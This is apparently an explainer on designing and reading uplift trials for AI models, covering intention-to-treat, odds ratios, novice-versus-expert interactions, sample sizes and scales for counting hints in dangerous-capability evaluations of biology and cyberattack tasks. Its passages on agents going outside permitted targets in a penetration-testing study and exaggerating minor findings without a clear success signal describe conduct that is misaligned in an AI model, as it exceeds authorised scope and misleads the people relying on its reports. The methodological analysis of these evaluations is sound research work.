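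Logs should record participants' web searches as well as their prompts to the model. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants found questions from two public benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench, posted in full online. The team stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early. It kept LAB-Bench because few of its questions could be found, and asked participants not to look at the answers. Searches that contain a question's exact wording are a sign of this problem, as are higher scores on public questions than on private ones of similar difficulty. The bias could favour either group, which is another reason to use private tasks.

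Graders shouldn't know which group the work came from. A colleague can remove names and shuffle the order, and a second grader can score a sample to see whether the two agree. But removing names may not hide the group. In Zhang and colleagues' study, people with models wrote responses that were about 38 words longer on average and contained more step-by-step lists, so an experienced grader could often guess the group from the style. Outcomes that a computer can check, such as a security flag or a program that passes its tests, are safer.

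Participants' opinions of their answers can't replace scoring. People with models were more confident at every check-in and scored higher, but the answers that participants rated 100% certain averaged about 0.45 with models and 0.35 without.

### Analysing the results

The main analysis should keep everyone in their randomly assigned group, an approach called intention to treat. This includes control participants who cheated and people who never opened the model. Removing people who broke the rules, as some of the practitioners suggested, can create a new bias. If the control participants who cheat are mostly the ones who are stuck, removing them leaves a control group of people who found the task easy, and the model looks less useful than it is.

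A better way to correct for cheating is to divide the measured uplift by the difference in model use between the groups. In the example above, everyone in the model group used a model and so did 20% of the control group, a difference of 80 percentage points. Dividing the measured uplift of 14.4 points by 0.8 gives the true effect, 18 points. This works only if group assignment affects results solely through model use, which is why the guidelines treat it as a secondary check. It also requires knowing how many people cheated, so an honest amnesty for those who admit it is very useful.

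A trial's result may still be hard to apply to the decision at hand. One practitioner pointed out that researchers have to restrict participants to a few routes through a task, so finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others. Another complained that AI companies' reports often leave out basic facts, such as whether participants had a day or a week. And when a new model comes out, researchers have to recruit a new group of people to repeat the trial, whereas they could simply rerun a benchmark.

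A staged launch is a cheaper option. Companies often can't give a new tool to all staff at once. If something unrelated to skill decides who gets it first, such as which office has the server capacity, comparing early and late users is nearly equivalent to running a trial.

### The biology trial in full

Zhang and colleagues ran a novice trial in which ten participants without STEM backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47 people, who had STEM backgrounds and Python experience, did the longer coding and agentic tasks, usually one each. The researchers randomly assigned these 47 people to work with or without models. All the tasks were on computers, so the study didn't test laboratory work.

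| Task set | Who did it | Time limit per task | Tasks | Participants per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Form Virology | STEM | 13 hours | 1 | 15 |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | STEM | 5 hours | 3 | 15 |
| World Class Biology | Non-STEM | 6 hours | 20 | 2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Non-STEM | 4 hours | 18 | 1 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Non-STEM | 1.5 hours | 60 | 2 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Non-STEM | 1.5 hours | 40 | 2 |
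| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Non-STEM | 1.5 hours | 40 | 2 |
| LAB-Bench | Non-STEM | 1.5 hours | 28 | 2 |

Novices with models did better than novices with only the internet on seven of the eight task sets. On the pathogen test, novices with models scored 0.413, compared with 0.104 for novices with only the internet and 0.310 for experts. On the molecular biology test, novices with models scored 0.253, below the experts' 0.325.

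The exception was Long-Form Virology, where people without models scored 0.582 and people with them scored 0.534, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper, so participants only had to read it, not find it. They also accidentally left a required part out of the instructions, so they could grade the last section on only seven of its ten criteria. Even so, the result suggests that much of the models' value on a task like this may come from finding the right source.

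Both groups scored zero on one of the three coding tasks. The largest gap was on another, where the average score was 0.778 with models and 0.167 without. Those averages come from about 15 people. If scoring was all or nothing, they would fit seven passes out of nine with models and one out of six without. An exact test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.04, which is below the usual 5% threshold but well above the guidelines' 0.5%. The effect may well be as big as it looks, but the sample is too small to establish its size.

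In ordinary English, the study's result is better described as "about 3.4 times as accurate", since accuracy was over 17% with models and about 5% without them. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, so multiplying 5% by it gives 21%, which is too high. The odds were 17 to 83 (0.205) with models and 5 to 95 (0.053) without them. Dividing the first by the second gives 3.9, and rounding can explain the difference from 4.16, because an unrounded control accuracy of 4.7% would produce that figure.

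Researchers often report odds ratios because standard statistical models for pass-or-fail data produce them, and because an odds ratio can apply to any starting rate without predicting a success rate above 100%. To turn one back into a success rate, use:

N₁ = (OR × N₀) ÷ (1 − N₀ + OR × N₀)

where OR is the odds ratio. With an odds ratio of 4.16, a starting rate of 5% becomes 18%, while 50% becomes 81%. The plain ratio is 3.6 in one case and 1.6 in the other. On the coding task, if the scores were pass rates, the plain ratio would be 4.7 and the odds ratio 17.5. Someone who wanted an impressive number could pick the larger one without saying anything false.

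The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87. For a starting accuracy of 5%, the same formula converts this to an accuracy with models of about 12% to 27%. Even at the top of that range, nearly three-quarters of the answers would be wrong.

The small number of participants is a bigger limitation than the width of the interval. Going by the table, the ten non-STEM participants produced nearly 400 answers. That is plenty for comparing how these ten people did with and without models, especially as each worked in both conditions. It is weaker evidence about novices in general, because one or two unusually good or bad users of AI could move the average.

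### What a cheap trial can establish

Nadgir and colleagues ran a much smaller study of a different task, running a published paper's code to check whether it produces the published result. Five of the study's authors tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and social science. Each took on ten papers, five with a coding agent (Codex CLI running GPT-5.4) and five without any generative AI, for 50 sessions in total. The team randomised the assignments and their order, made sure every paper was attempted both with and without the agent, and did not assign anyone a paper they had helped select.

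Work took 2.11 times as long without the agent as with it. The reported standard error gives a 95% interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.8. Five people were enough for such a clear result because the analysis adjusted for each person's speed and each paper's difficulty, which left much less noise than comparing two separate groups of people would have. The true gap is probably larger, since five of the 25 sessions without the agent hit the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with it did.

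So a small study can show that an agent saves a particular group of people a lot of time. All five participants here had master's degrees in data science and experience with this kind of work, so the results can't show that the job has become accessible to novices. The main outcome was also time. At least one attempt matched the published figure for 18 of the 20 papers, but that tally combines attempts with and without the agent, and the researchers had no independently verified answers to check against. Participants who are also authors may hope for a particular result, and the team published the session logs partly so that others could look for signs of this.

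In the small study, participants reported that the agent did all the work in 19 of its 25 sessions, apart from two setup steps that the researchers had reserved for people. The job is therefore a promising candidate for a trial with novices, who might have little to do except start the agent. Trained people without an agent ran out of time in a fifth of their three-hour sessions, so a trial would almost certainly need to give unaided novices longer.

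## Telling novice uplift apart from expert uplift

A trial with novices alone can show that a model helps them, but not whether it helps them more than it helps experts. Suppose novices' success rate rises by 20 percentage points with the model. If experts' rate also rises by 20 points, the model has helped both groups equally and the gap between them is unchanged. If experts' rate stays the same, the gap has narrowed by 20 points. Researchers need both groups in the same trial to tell these cases apart.

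### The two-by-two design

The design has four groups: novices and experts, each with and without the model. Researchers sort recruits by skill, preferably with a test of the specialist subject, and then give the model to a random half of each skill group. Everyone attempts the same tasks under the same time limit and scoring. The results give the novices' scores without and with the model (N₀ and N₁) and the experts' scores without and with it (E₀ and E₁). The difference in uplift is (N₁ − N₀) − (E₁ − E₀). Statisticians call this an interaction because it measures how much the model's effect depends on skill.

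*Empowering Clinical Trial Design through AI* (2025) describes a small randomised trial that analysed statisticians and non-statisticians separately. The non-statisticians came from fields such as computer science and biomedical science. The 36 participants had three hours to choose the right statistical test for various scenarios and work out how many people each study would need. Half of them, chosen at random, had PowerGPT, an AI tool for this job. If statisticians and non-statisticians were evenly split between those with and without the tool, each of the four groups would have only nine people.

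Researchers can randomise access to the model but not expertise. They can therefore attribute each group's uplift to the model, but the difference between the two uplifts may come from something that tends to go with expertise. For example, if the experts have used coding agents for a year and the novices never have, the difference may partly reflect experience with AI. It helps to recruit novices and experts with similar AI experience.

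A common mistake is to conclude that novices gained more than experts because only the novices' uplift was statistically significant. Suppose novices gain 20 points and experts gain 12, each with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 9 points. Only the novices' gain is significant at the 5% level. But the difference between the gains (the interaction) is 8 points with a standard error of about 13, which is very weak evidence that novices gained more. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, suggests this mistake as one reason so many interaction studies seem to have worked. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends naming the skill groups in advance and testing the interaction itself.

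*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) came close to the full design. It tested 24 self-described novices and 24 self-described experts on software reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Each participant analysed two programs, one with a language model's help and one without. Two researchers scored the written explanations from 0 to 8, and the main measure was points per minute. Novices' average rate rose significantly with a model, by about 98% (p = 0.03), while experts' gain was marginal and not significant. The paper concludes that model assistance narrows the expertise gap.

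That conclusion may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. The study tested the two groups separately, so it didn't show that novices gained more than experts. The paper also gives the rate for unaided novices as 0.04 points per minute in one place and 0.06 in another, compared with 0.07 for novices using a model. The 98% gain depends on the lower figure. The novices also had two years of reverse-engineering experience on average, so they were more like junior practitioners.

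Basque and colleagues also found no significant difference between novices with a model and experts, and they describe this as novices reaching expert levels. But a small study can easily miss a real difference. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, used a better test. It checked whether the data could rule out AI agents being more than one point worse than the top human group. Three agents working alone passed this test on both programs from the first study. Participants in the first study used models such as GPT-4o, so its results may be a poor guide to what novices or experts would gain today.

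### Floors and ceilings

A floor effect occurs when a task is so hard that novices fail with or without the model, so their measured uplift is zero however much they learned from it. A ceiling effect occurs when experts nearly always pass unaided, which leaves little room for the model to improve their success rate. Floor effects make the model look more useful to experts than to novices, and ceiling effects do the reverse.

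*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) had novices and experts attempt hacking challenges, first without a model and then with Meta's Llama 3 405B. Even with the model, no novice completed every phase of a challenge, a floor effect that makes novice uplift hard to detect. Neither group's completion rate changed significantly, and experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model. Because everyone worked without the model first, they could reuse what they had learned in the second stage, which would inflate the measured uplift. Some participants also hesitated to interrupt the model's long answers because they wanted to give the observers complete output, which would reduce the measured uplift.

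The usual remedy for floor and ceiling effects is to use tasks of varying difficulty, with a pilot to find the ones that neither group always fails or always passes. Both groups need to do the same tasks, because if novices got easy ones and experts got hard ones, the two uplifts would come from different work. Scoring each stage of a task also helps with floor effects, since a novice who gets halfway scores higher than one who never starts. Completion time can reveal expert uplift when success rates can't, because experts who always pass may still finish faster with the model.

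An open-ended task has no fixed maximum score. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used one to study penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The study paired 40 people by experience and randomly gave one person in each pair a coding agent. Everyone had eight hours to look for weaknesses in identical copies of a simulated network, and experts scored each confirmed finding by severity.

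People with the agent made more valid findings and covered more of the network, although the highest individual score went to someone without it. Those with the agent also went outside the permitted targets much more often, which is a serious failing in a professional tester. A trial that counted only findings would have missed this. The study shows that a model can help experienced people on a task where they have plenty of room to improve, but it had no novice group, so it can't show whether the model helps them more than it would help novices.

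### Points or odds

Even with no floor or ceiling effects, which group appears to gain more can depend on how researchers express the gains. If novices go from 5% to 15% and experts from 50% to 70%, experts gain more in percentage points (20 versus 10), but novices gain more relative to where they started (200% versus 40%).

| Measure | Novices | Experts | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points gained | 10 | 20 | Experts |
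| Ratio of success rates | 3.0 | 1.4 | Novices |
| Odds ratio | 3.4 | 2.3 | Novices |
| Fall in failure rate | 11% | 40% | Experts |

All four rows are correct. They conflict because the same help raises the success rate by different amounts depending on where a person starts. If a model triples everyone's odds of success, a person at 5% rises to 14%, a person at 50% rises to 75%, and a person at 90% rises to 96%. The person who starts at 50% gains by far the most percentage points. Whichever skill group starts near the middle will therefore tend to have the bigger uplift in points, and a harder or easier task could reverse the result.

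Ratios have the opposite bias, since a group that already succeeds 60% of the time can't improve by a factor of more than 1.67. This matters for headlines like the one in Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, which reports that the advantage of AI-assisted teams in a hacking competition fell from 3.2 times overall to 1.69 times among the top 5%.

Percentage points are the right scale for counting extra successes. In the example above, an employer with ten novices and ten experts would get one extra success from the novices and two from the experts. Odds are better for judging whether a model helps people by a similar amount regardless of where they start. Researchers should name the scale they will use in their published plan.

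Sometimes the choice of scale doesn't matter. If novices start behind experts and finish level or ahead, they have gained more on any scale that ranks results in the same order. The same is true if novices improve and experts get worse. But if novices are still behind experts when both use the model, it's worth checking both percentage points and odds. For example, if novices go from 10% to 55% and experts from 70% to 90%, novices gain 45 points against the experts' 20, and their odds of success grow 11 times against 3.9 times. Novices gain more on both scales, so it's fairly safe to conclude that the model helped them more.

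### Why the difference takes so many people to measure

Chance error is much larger for a difference between two uplifts than for one uplift. Let σ² be the variance of one person's result, meaning how widely results spread around the average, and let n be the number of people in each group. For a pass-or-fail task with success rate p, σ² is p(1 − p). Then:

- the variance of one group's average is σ²/n;
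- an uplift subtracts one average from another, so its variance is 2σ²/n;
- the difference in uplift involves four averages, so its variance is 4σ²/n.

The variances add even though the averages are subtracted, because each group's chance errors are independent. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it is about 1.4 times as large for the difference between the two uplifts as for one uplift. Matching the precision of a single uplift estimate takes twice as many people per group, and there are four groups instead of two, so the whole trial needs four times as many people.

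That factor of four assumes that experts gain nothing, so the difference in uplift is as large as the uplift itself. If experts also gain something, the difference is smaller and the trial has to be larger still. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) assumes an interaction half the size of the main effect. Halving the effect quadruples the required sample, on top of the original factor of four. In an example from Data Colada, the second group's effect is 70% smaller than the first group's, and a study of 100 people has to grow to 800.

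For pass-or-fail tasks, the sample-size formula for a novice trial extends to four groups:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [N₀(1 − N₀) + N₁(1 − N₁) + E₀(1 − E₀) + E₁(1 − E₁)] ÷ D²

where D is the expected difference in uplift. Suppose novices go from 20% to 38% and experts from 60% to 65%, so D is 0.13. The bracket comes to 0.863, and n is about 400 per group, or 1,600 people in all. Detecting the novices' uplift alone would take 192. Few research teams could recruit 800 experts in anything.

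A study needs fewer participants if each person works both with and without the model. The researchers measure each participant's uplift, then compare the average for novices with the average for experts. If a person's results on the two tasks correlate at 0.5, this design needs about 400 people instead of 1,600. Using each person twice halves the number, and removing differences in general ability halves it again. Basque and colleagues collected their data this way, but the statistical tests they describe are for independent groups and don't use the pairing. The design requires two tasks of equal difficulty.

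*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports on volunteers who went through a test protocol, and concludes that statistical power and formal hypothesis testing don't make sense for uplift studies because people vary too much and outcomes are too hard to measure. It favors detailed descriptions of how AI changes what people do. These are very useful for finding out where novices get stuck, but a few well-described cases can't support the claim that novices gain more than experts, which is a claim about quantities.

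### RAND's trial for the UK AI Security Institute

The UK institute commissioned RAND to run a trial that compared skill groups. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, recruited 157 people and gave half of them AI tools between September 2025 and January 2026. The skill tiers included novices and a more technical group. Some of the technical participants had a security background, but the study was about people below expert level, so its upper tier doesn't represent experts. The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

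Participants attempted three simulated end-to-end attacks of increasing difficulty. Nearly everyone failed the harder two with or without AI, so completion rates on those tasks were too low to show much difference in either group. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Among those who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster.

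Both comparisons suggest that novices gained more, but the results were generally not statistically significant, and RAND describes the evidence as limited. A trial of this size can establish little about the difference, as a rough calculation shows. If the participants made up four equal groups of 39, and about 30% of each group completed the easiest attack, the standard error would be about 7 points for one group's completion rate, 10 for the uplift among either novices or technical participants, and 15 for the difference between those two uplifts. A 95% confidence interval around the observed difference of 13 points would then run from about −16 to +42 points, so technical participants could have gained considerably more than novices.

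Under the same assumptions, a trial would have about a one-in-seven chance of detecting a true 13-point difference, so the non-significant result is very weak evidence that the two tiers benefit equally.

The speed figures are also limited because they cover only people who finished. Random assignment makes the full groups comparable, but not the finishers within them. If AI allows some weaker novices to finish slowly when they would otherwise have failed, their slow times make the AI group's speed advantage look smaller. One way to avoid this is to compare the share of everyone in each group who has finished after one hour, two hours and so on.

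Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain, a pattern Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave novices some mixture of basic skills and the motivation to carry on, rather than making them better at every step.

AI can raise novices' completion rate substantially just by helping them get started. Suppose 40% of novices without AI get through the first step, compared with 70% of those with AI, and 60% of those who get through it in each group finish the task. The completion rates are then 24% and 42%, and the 18-point uplift comes entirely from help with the first step. Technical participants, who mostly know how to begin, would gain much less from the same help.

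But the pattern could also appear if AI helped throughout. Some of the people who reach the later steps with AI would have dropped out without it, so the AI group at those steps is probably weaker on average than the unaided group. That would hide some of the help AI gives at those steps. To separate the two explanations, researchers could start some randomly chosen novices at a later step, again with and without AI.

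Refusals also affected the results. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the help people got from models with safeguards in place. It also mostly measured chatbots. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that coding agents later solved all the same challenges, so the trial's numbers are best read as results for 2025.

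### METR's trials of experienced developers

The best-known result on expert uplift comes from METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. In early 2025, it asked 16 experienced open-source developers to list tasks in projects they knew well, then randomly allowed or banned AI for each of the 246 tasks. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to speed them up, and afterwards still thought it had.

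This trial had no beginners, so it isn't evidence that AI helps beginners and hinders experts, though people sometimes cite it that way. Adding a novice result from another study with a different task and model wouldn't support that claim either. The trial did show that experts can lose time to a tool they believe is helping them, which is a good reason not to measure uplift by asking people.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced completion times by an estimated 18% for the returning developers (with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and 4% for the new recruits (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both intervals include no effect. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger.

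The main reason is that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One participant finished none of the tasks they had to do without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Some developers also ran several agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, so it was hard to measure how long each task took.

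Refusals to take part can seriously bias the two-by-two design. If the experts who gain most from AI refuse to join a trial in which they might lose access to it, the remaining experts will have a smaller uplift than experts in general. Novices who have never done the work have less reason to refuse. The trial would then overstate how much more novices gain than experts, even if participants were perfectly randomised.

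The tasks that developers did submit give some evidence of this variation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developer with the largest estimated gain was 25% faster, though the highest of 57 noisy estimates will tend to be too high.

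METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone gets the same task. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. That would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but it would make recruitment harder and the estimates less precise.

Researchers have also tried to estimate expert uplift without a control group. In an exploratory analysis of 5,305 coding-agent transcripts from seven of its technical staff, METR (2026) had a language model judge how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The agents saved time by an estimated factor of about 1.5 to 13, but only on tasks that staff had chosen to do with an agent. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. His economic models imply that coding agents alone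 have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though others at METR disagree. These figures are far higher than the trial's, and it's unclear how much of the gap comes from better tools, different people or weaker methods.

### Which uplift matters more

For some risks, it is fairly clear whether novice or expert uplift matters more. If the concern is that AI will speed up AI research, expert uplift matters most, because experts do nearly all of that research. People disagree about which matters more for biological weapons, where both trained and untrained people might attempt serious harm.

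One reason to concentrate on experts is that they should get useful help from a model before novices do, because they know which questions to ask and can recognise a bad answer. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that models in a laboratory trial often gave novices incorrect advice, which a trained biologist would have had a better chance of catching. If expert uplift comes first, a company that waits for novices to succeed before adding safeguards will add them too late.

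Past attackers also tended to have training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees. US investigators attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a senior government biodefence researcher. Someone with most of the necessary skills may need help with only the one they lack.

The case for concentrating on novices is their number. The United States has roughly 300 million people and perhaps 200,000 with biology PhDs. If one person in a million in each group were willing to attempt mass harm, there would be 300 willing novices and, on average, 0.2 willing experts. Raising the novices' success rate by 0.1 percentage points would add 0.3 expected successes, while raising the experts' rate by 20 percentage points would add only 0.04.

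This calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. If a successful expert would do ten times as much damage as a successful novice, expert uplift comes out slightly ahead. Past cases also suggest that willingness may not be equally common in both groups, although there have been too few attacks to be sure. If AI mainly helps novices get started and keep going, as RAND's trial suggests, it could increase the number of serious attempts as well as the success rate.

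The claim about timing is plausible but unproven. RAND's results and those of Basque and colleagues lean towards larger gains for less skilled people, but neither establishes this, and RAND's study included no true experts. The lead time could also be short. Expertise helps a person use a model well as long as the model can only assist. Once an agent can do the whole task alone, a novice who can start the agent gets most of the benefit at once.

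Much of the dispute is about complete novices and experts, and researchers could learn more from a trial that also includes a middle group, such as people with a bachelor's degree in biology. These people greatly outnumber researchers with PhDs and need less help than complete novices. If a trial groups them with either novices or experts, researchers could miss those who succeed only with a model's help.

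## Counting the hints a model is given

A model's result depends on what people tell it as well as on what it can do. If a coding agent solves a security challenge after a specialist tells it which file contains the flaw, the success doesn't show that a novice could have done the same, because a novice might never have found that file. Anyone who uses solo runs as evidence about novices has to record every hint, meaning any information or structure beyond the plain goal, and work out who could have supplied it.

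Hints can account for most of a result. *Memphis* (2026) describes a simulated task, based on a model's real-world attempt, in which an agent has to get lamps made. Some trials included a hint containing much of what the original model had to find out, such as where to buy parts and who could wire them. One agent, Sol, averaged 1.0 lamps per trial without the hint and 9.2 with it. The 95% intervals (0.0 to 2.6 and 7.4 to 11.2) do not overlap, though each average comes from only five random seeds. Without the hint, Sol turned down folding stands because it compared their price with that of an electrical part instead of with its budget. A reader who saw only the 9.2 would wrongly credit Sol with knowledge that came from the earlier attempt.

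### Where hints get in

| Where the hint enters | Example | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the goal | "Recalibrate the sensor" instead of "the readings are wrong" | Often only an expert |
| List of subtasks | The steps in the right order | Usually an expert |
| Named tools or files | "The problem is in the login code" | Depends on how easy it is to find out |
| Ready-made toolkit | Software that turns a plan into working commands | An expert builds it, but a novice may be able to download it |
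| Feedback from the scorer | "Six of nine tests passed" | No one, unless the real task gives the same feedback |
| A person who steps in | Suggesting a new method when the run stalls | Depends on the person |

Feedback from the scorer is easy to overlook as a hint because it looks like part of the test. In a security challenge, the agent can tell it has succeeded when it finds the flag. *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, by the security companies Wiz Research and Irregular, reports that without a clear signal like this, agents tended to produce false positives and exaggerate minor findings. Someone checking a real website has no flag to look for, so scores on these challenges probably overstate how useful an agent would be to them.

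*A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett et al., 2026) describes a registered trial that limits this feedback. Employees of an IT firm in India wrote code for an internal application, and after each submission the platform showed them only how many tests their code had passed. Even this count helps people who can submit as often as they like, because they can make small changes and keep the ones that raise it.

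If someone gives a hint during a run, as the organisers of Project Fetch did for one team, researchers should record its exact wording and count the run as a failure at the level of help it started with. If the run failed because the test itself was broken, for example because the researchers gave the agent the wrong password, they can fix the mistake and start again without counting a failure.

Some failures fall between these cases, because a better prompt or better software would fix them without specialist knowledge. METR's (2024) guidance on testing for dangerous abilities recommends making some basic improvements first, then treating the remaining failures differently depending on whether further work would easily fix them. If an afternoon's work on the software would fix a failure, that failure is weak evidence that the model can't do the task.

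### A scale of hint levels

A fixed scale makes results comparable. The example in this table is a museum employee who wants the temperature readings from an old device that came without software.

| Level | What the agent gets | Example | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The bare goal in lay words | "This box records the temperature in our storeroom. Put the readings in a spreadsheet." | Any novice |
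| 1 | The name of the field or tool | "It's a data logger with a serial port." | A novice who looks up the model number |
| 2 | Ordered subtasks | "Find the port, set the connection speed, request the data, decode it, save it." | An expert, or a novice with a good manual |
| 3 | A fix for the particular obstacle | "The numbers look wrong because the two bytes of each reading are in reverse order." | An expert who has examined the data |
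| 4 | Part of the solution | Working code that decodes one reading | An expert |

Each level includes the help from the levels below it. Researchers should write all five before the main test, using a pilot to find the obstacle for level 3. Every run should start in a fresh session so that the agent can't reuse notes from a run with more help. Researchers should run each level several times and report the lowest one that meets the pass standard. *The Agent's First Day* (2026) used tiered hints on hard simulated workplace tasks and found a significant gap between GPT-4o's best performance alone and its performance with human clues.

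Each hint level usually needs more than five runs. If the pass standard is 80% reliability, five successes in five runs aren't enough, because an agent that succeeds only 55% of the time has a one-in-twenty chance of getting the same result. Showing 80% reliability at 95% confidence takes 14 successes in 14 runs, or 21 in 22. Each level also gives the agent another chance to pass by luck, so it's worth repeating the lowest passing level with new runs before reporting it.

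Working up from the bare goal finds the lowest level of help at which the agent passes. Starting at level 4 and working down until the agent fails might save money, but it can miss that level. Extra help sometimes makes agents worse, so an agent could fail at level 2 and pass at level 1.

### Who could have supplied the hint

A novice may be able to use an agent that needs only level 1 hints, but probably not one that needs level 3 hints. Experts may misjudge this boundary because it's easy to forget that they once had to learn what they know. A small pilot is a better guide. Researchers can give a few novices only the goal, ordinary internet access and an hour, then see which hints they find on their own.

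Even an expert couldn't give some hints without having already solved the task. The person who wrote a security challenge knows which file contains the flaw, but a specialist seeing the challenge for the first time doesn't. The hint in *Memphis* also relied on hindsight. Researchers should label such hints separately, because they exaggerate what both experts and novices could do with the agent.

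A toolkit's category can change once it is released. A specialist may take months to write one, but a novice may then only need to download it. If novices in the pilot can find and install the toolkit, it counts as something a novice could supply, and its release date matters as much as the model's.

Even the bare goal can contain a hint if a specialist wrote it. To check for this, researchers can show 20 novices the starting situation and an example of the finished result, without using technical terms, and ask what prompt they would type. The agent then attempts the task five times with each prompt. If it succeeds in 90% of runs with the researchers' wording and 50% with the novices' prompts, the researchers' wording added 40 percentage points to the success rate. RAND moved toward this approach by using plain prompts when it tested the coding agents that Sperisen and colleagues describe.

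Bennett and colleagues designed a trial to measure the effect of wording, randomising 6,806 employees and expecting about 5,000 to attend. Each person received half the tasks as formal specifications and half as transcripts of interviews with a non-technical colleague. The models also attempted every task alone in both formats, using three prompt scripts with three repetitions. The researchers have not yet published results.

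Two features of the design may make wording look less important than it is. Both formats contain everything needed to pass the tests, but a real novice might leave out a detail without knowing it matters. The researchers also removed tasks that the strongest model solved on its first attempt when given the formal specification. This lowers the model's score on formal specifications more than its score on interviews, so the measured gap is probably too small.

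### Measuring a hint in bits

Hint levels rank hints but don't measure how much information each one gives. Information theory measures this in bits. If there are N equally likely approaches and only one works, naming it supplies log₂ N bits. Naming the right one of 8 supplies 3 bits, and naming the right one of 1,024 supplies 10. More generally, if an agent would have chosen the right approach with probability p, naming it supplies log₂(1/p) bits.

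Suppose an agent chooses at random among eight approaches, only one of which works, and completes the task 80% of the time when it chooses that one. Without a hint, it succeeds in 10% of runs. A 3-bit hint is enough to identify the right approach, and raises the success rate to 80%. A patient novice who can recognise a correct result could get much the same benefit by having the agent try all eight approaches. Trying every approach wouldn't be a practical substitute for a 20-bit hint, which picks one out of about a million.

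The same hint gives less information to a better model. If a newer agent would choose the right approach seven times out of eight without the hint, naming that approach supplies only log₂(8/7) bits, or about 0.2.

The number of bits in a hint doesn't measure the expertise needed to supply it. A novice can copy a 20-digit serial number (about 66 bits) from a label, but may need years of training to answer one yes-or-no question about whether a statistical method suits the data. A useful record therefore gives each hint's size and source.

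Estimating p is difficult. One evaluator might list 8 possible approaches and another 80, which would make the same hint worth 3 bits or 6.3 bits. A better method is to run the agent without the hint and count how often it tries the right approach. If it does so in 5 of 40 runs, p is about one-eighth.

### Google DeepMind's count of expert help

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) used bits to estimate how likely an agent was to complete a task it had always failed. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) explains and tests the method. At each step, the model generates several possible next actions, and the researchers rank them by the probability the model assigns to each, highest first. An expert reads down the list and picks the first action that seems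 likely to make progress.

Picking the action in position i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits. The first action counts as 1 bit, the second as about 2.6 and the tenth as about 6.8. The researchers add up the bits over the whole task, and a total of b bits gives an estimated success rate of 1 in 2ᵇ.

The formula assigns the action in position i a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)). These probabilities (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) add up to 1, but they aren't based on how often the model's actions work. This problem is clearest on easy steps. If the expert picks the first action at all ten steps of a task, the expert's choices count as 10 bits of help and the estimated success rate is 1 in 1,024, even if the agent could complete the task nearly every time without help.

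Højmark and colleagues tried the method on tasks whose true success rates they had measured. Its estimates were consistently too low and correlated little with those rates. A total in bits therefore can't replace a measured success rate, although the expert's choices may still show where the agent needed help.

The same researchers tested DeepMind's milestone method, which splits a task into stages that the agent must complete in order. The agent starts each stage with the earlier ones finished, and the success rates are multiplied to estimate the success rate on the whole task. This worked well when the graders required every milestone in order. But when only the final answer counted, the true success rate was outside the estimate's 97.5% interval on seven of ten tasks. The estimates were too low because agents can reach the right answer without following the milestones.

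Later work seems to have used the milestones more than the bits. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends milestones to capture gradual improvement instead of only passes and failures. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a result from the original study, in which two Gemini models failed all ten unguided runs at each of four milestones. Phuong and colleagues had estimated the chance of completing the whole task in one trial at less than 1 in 2,700.

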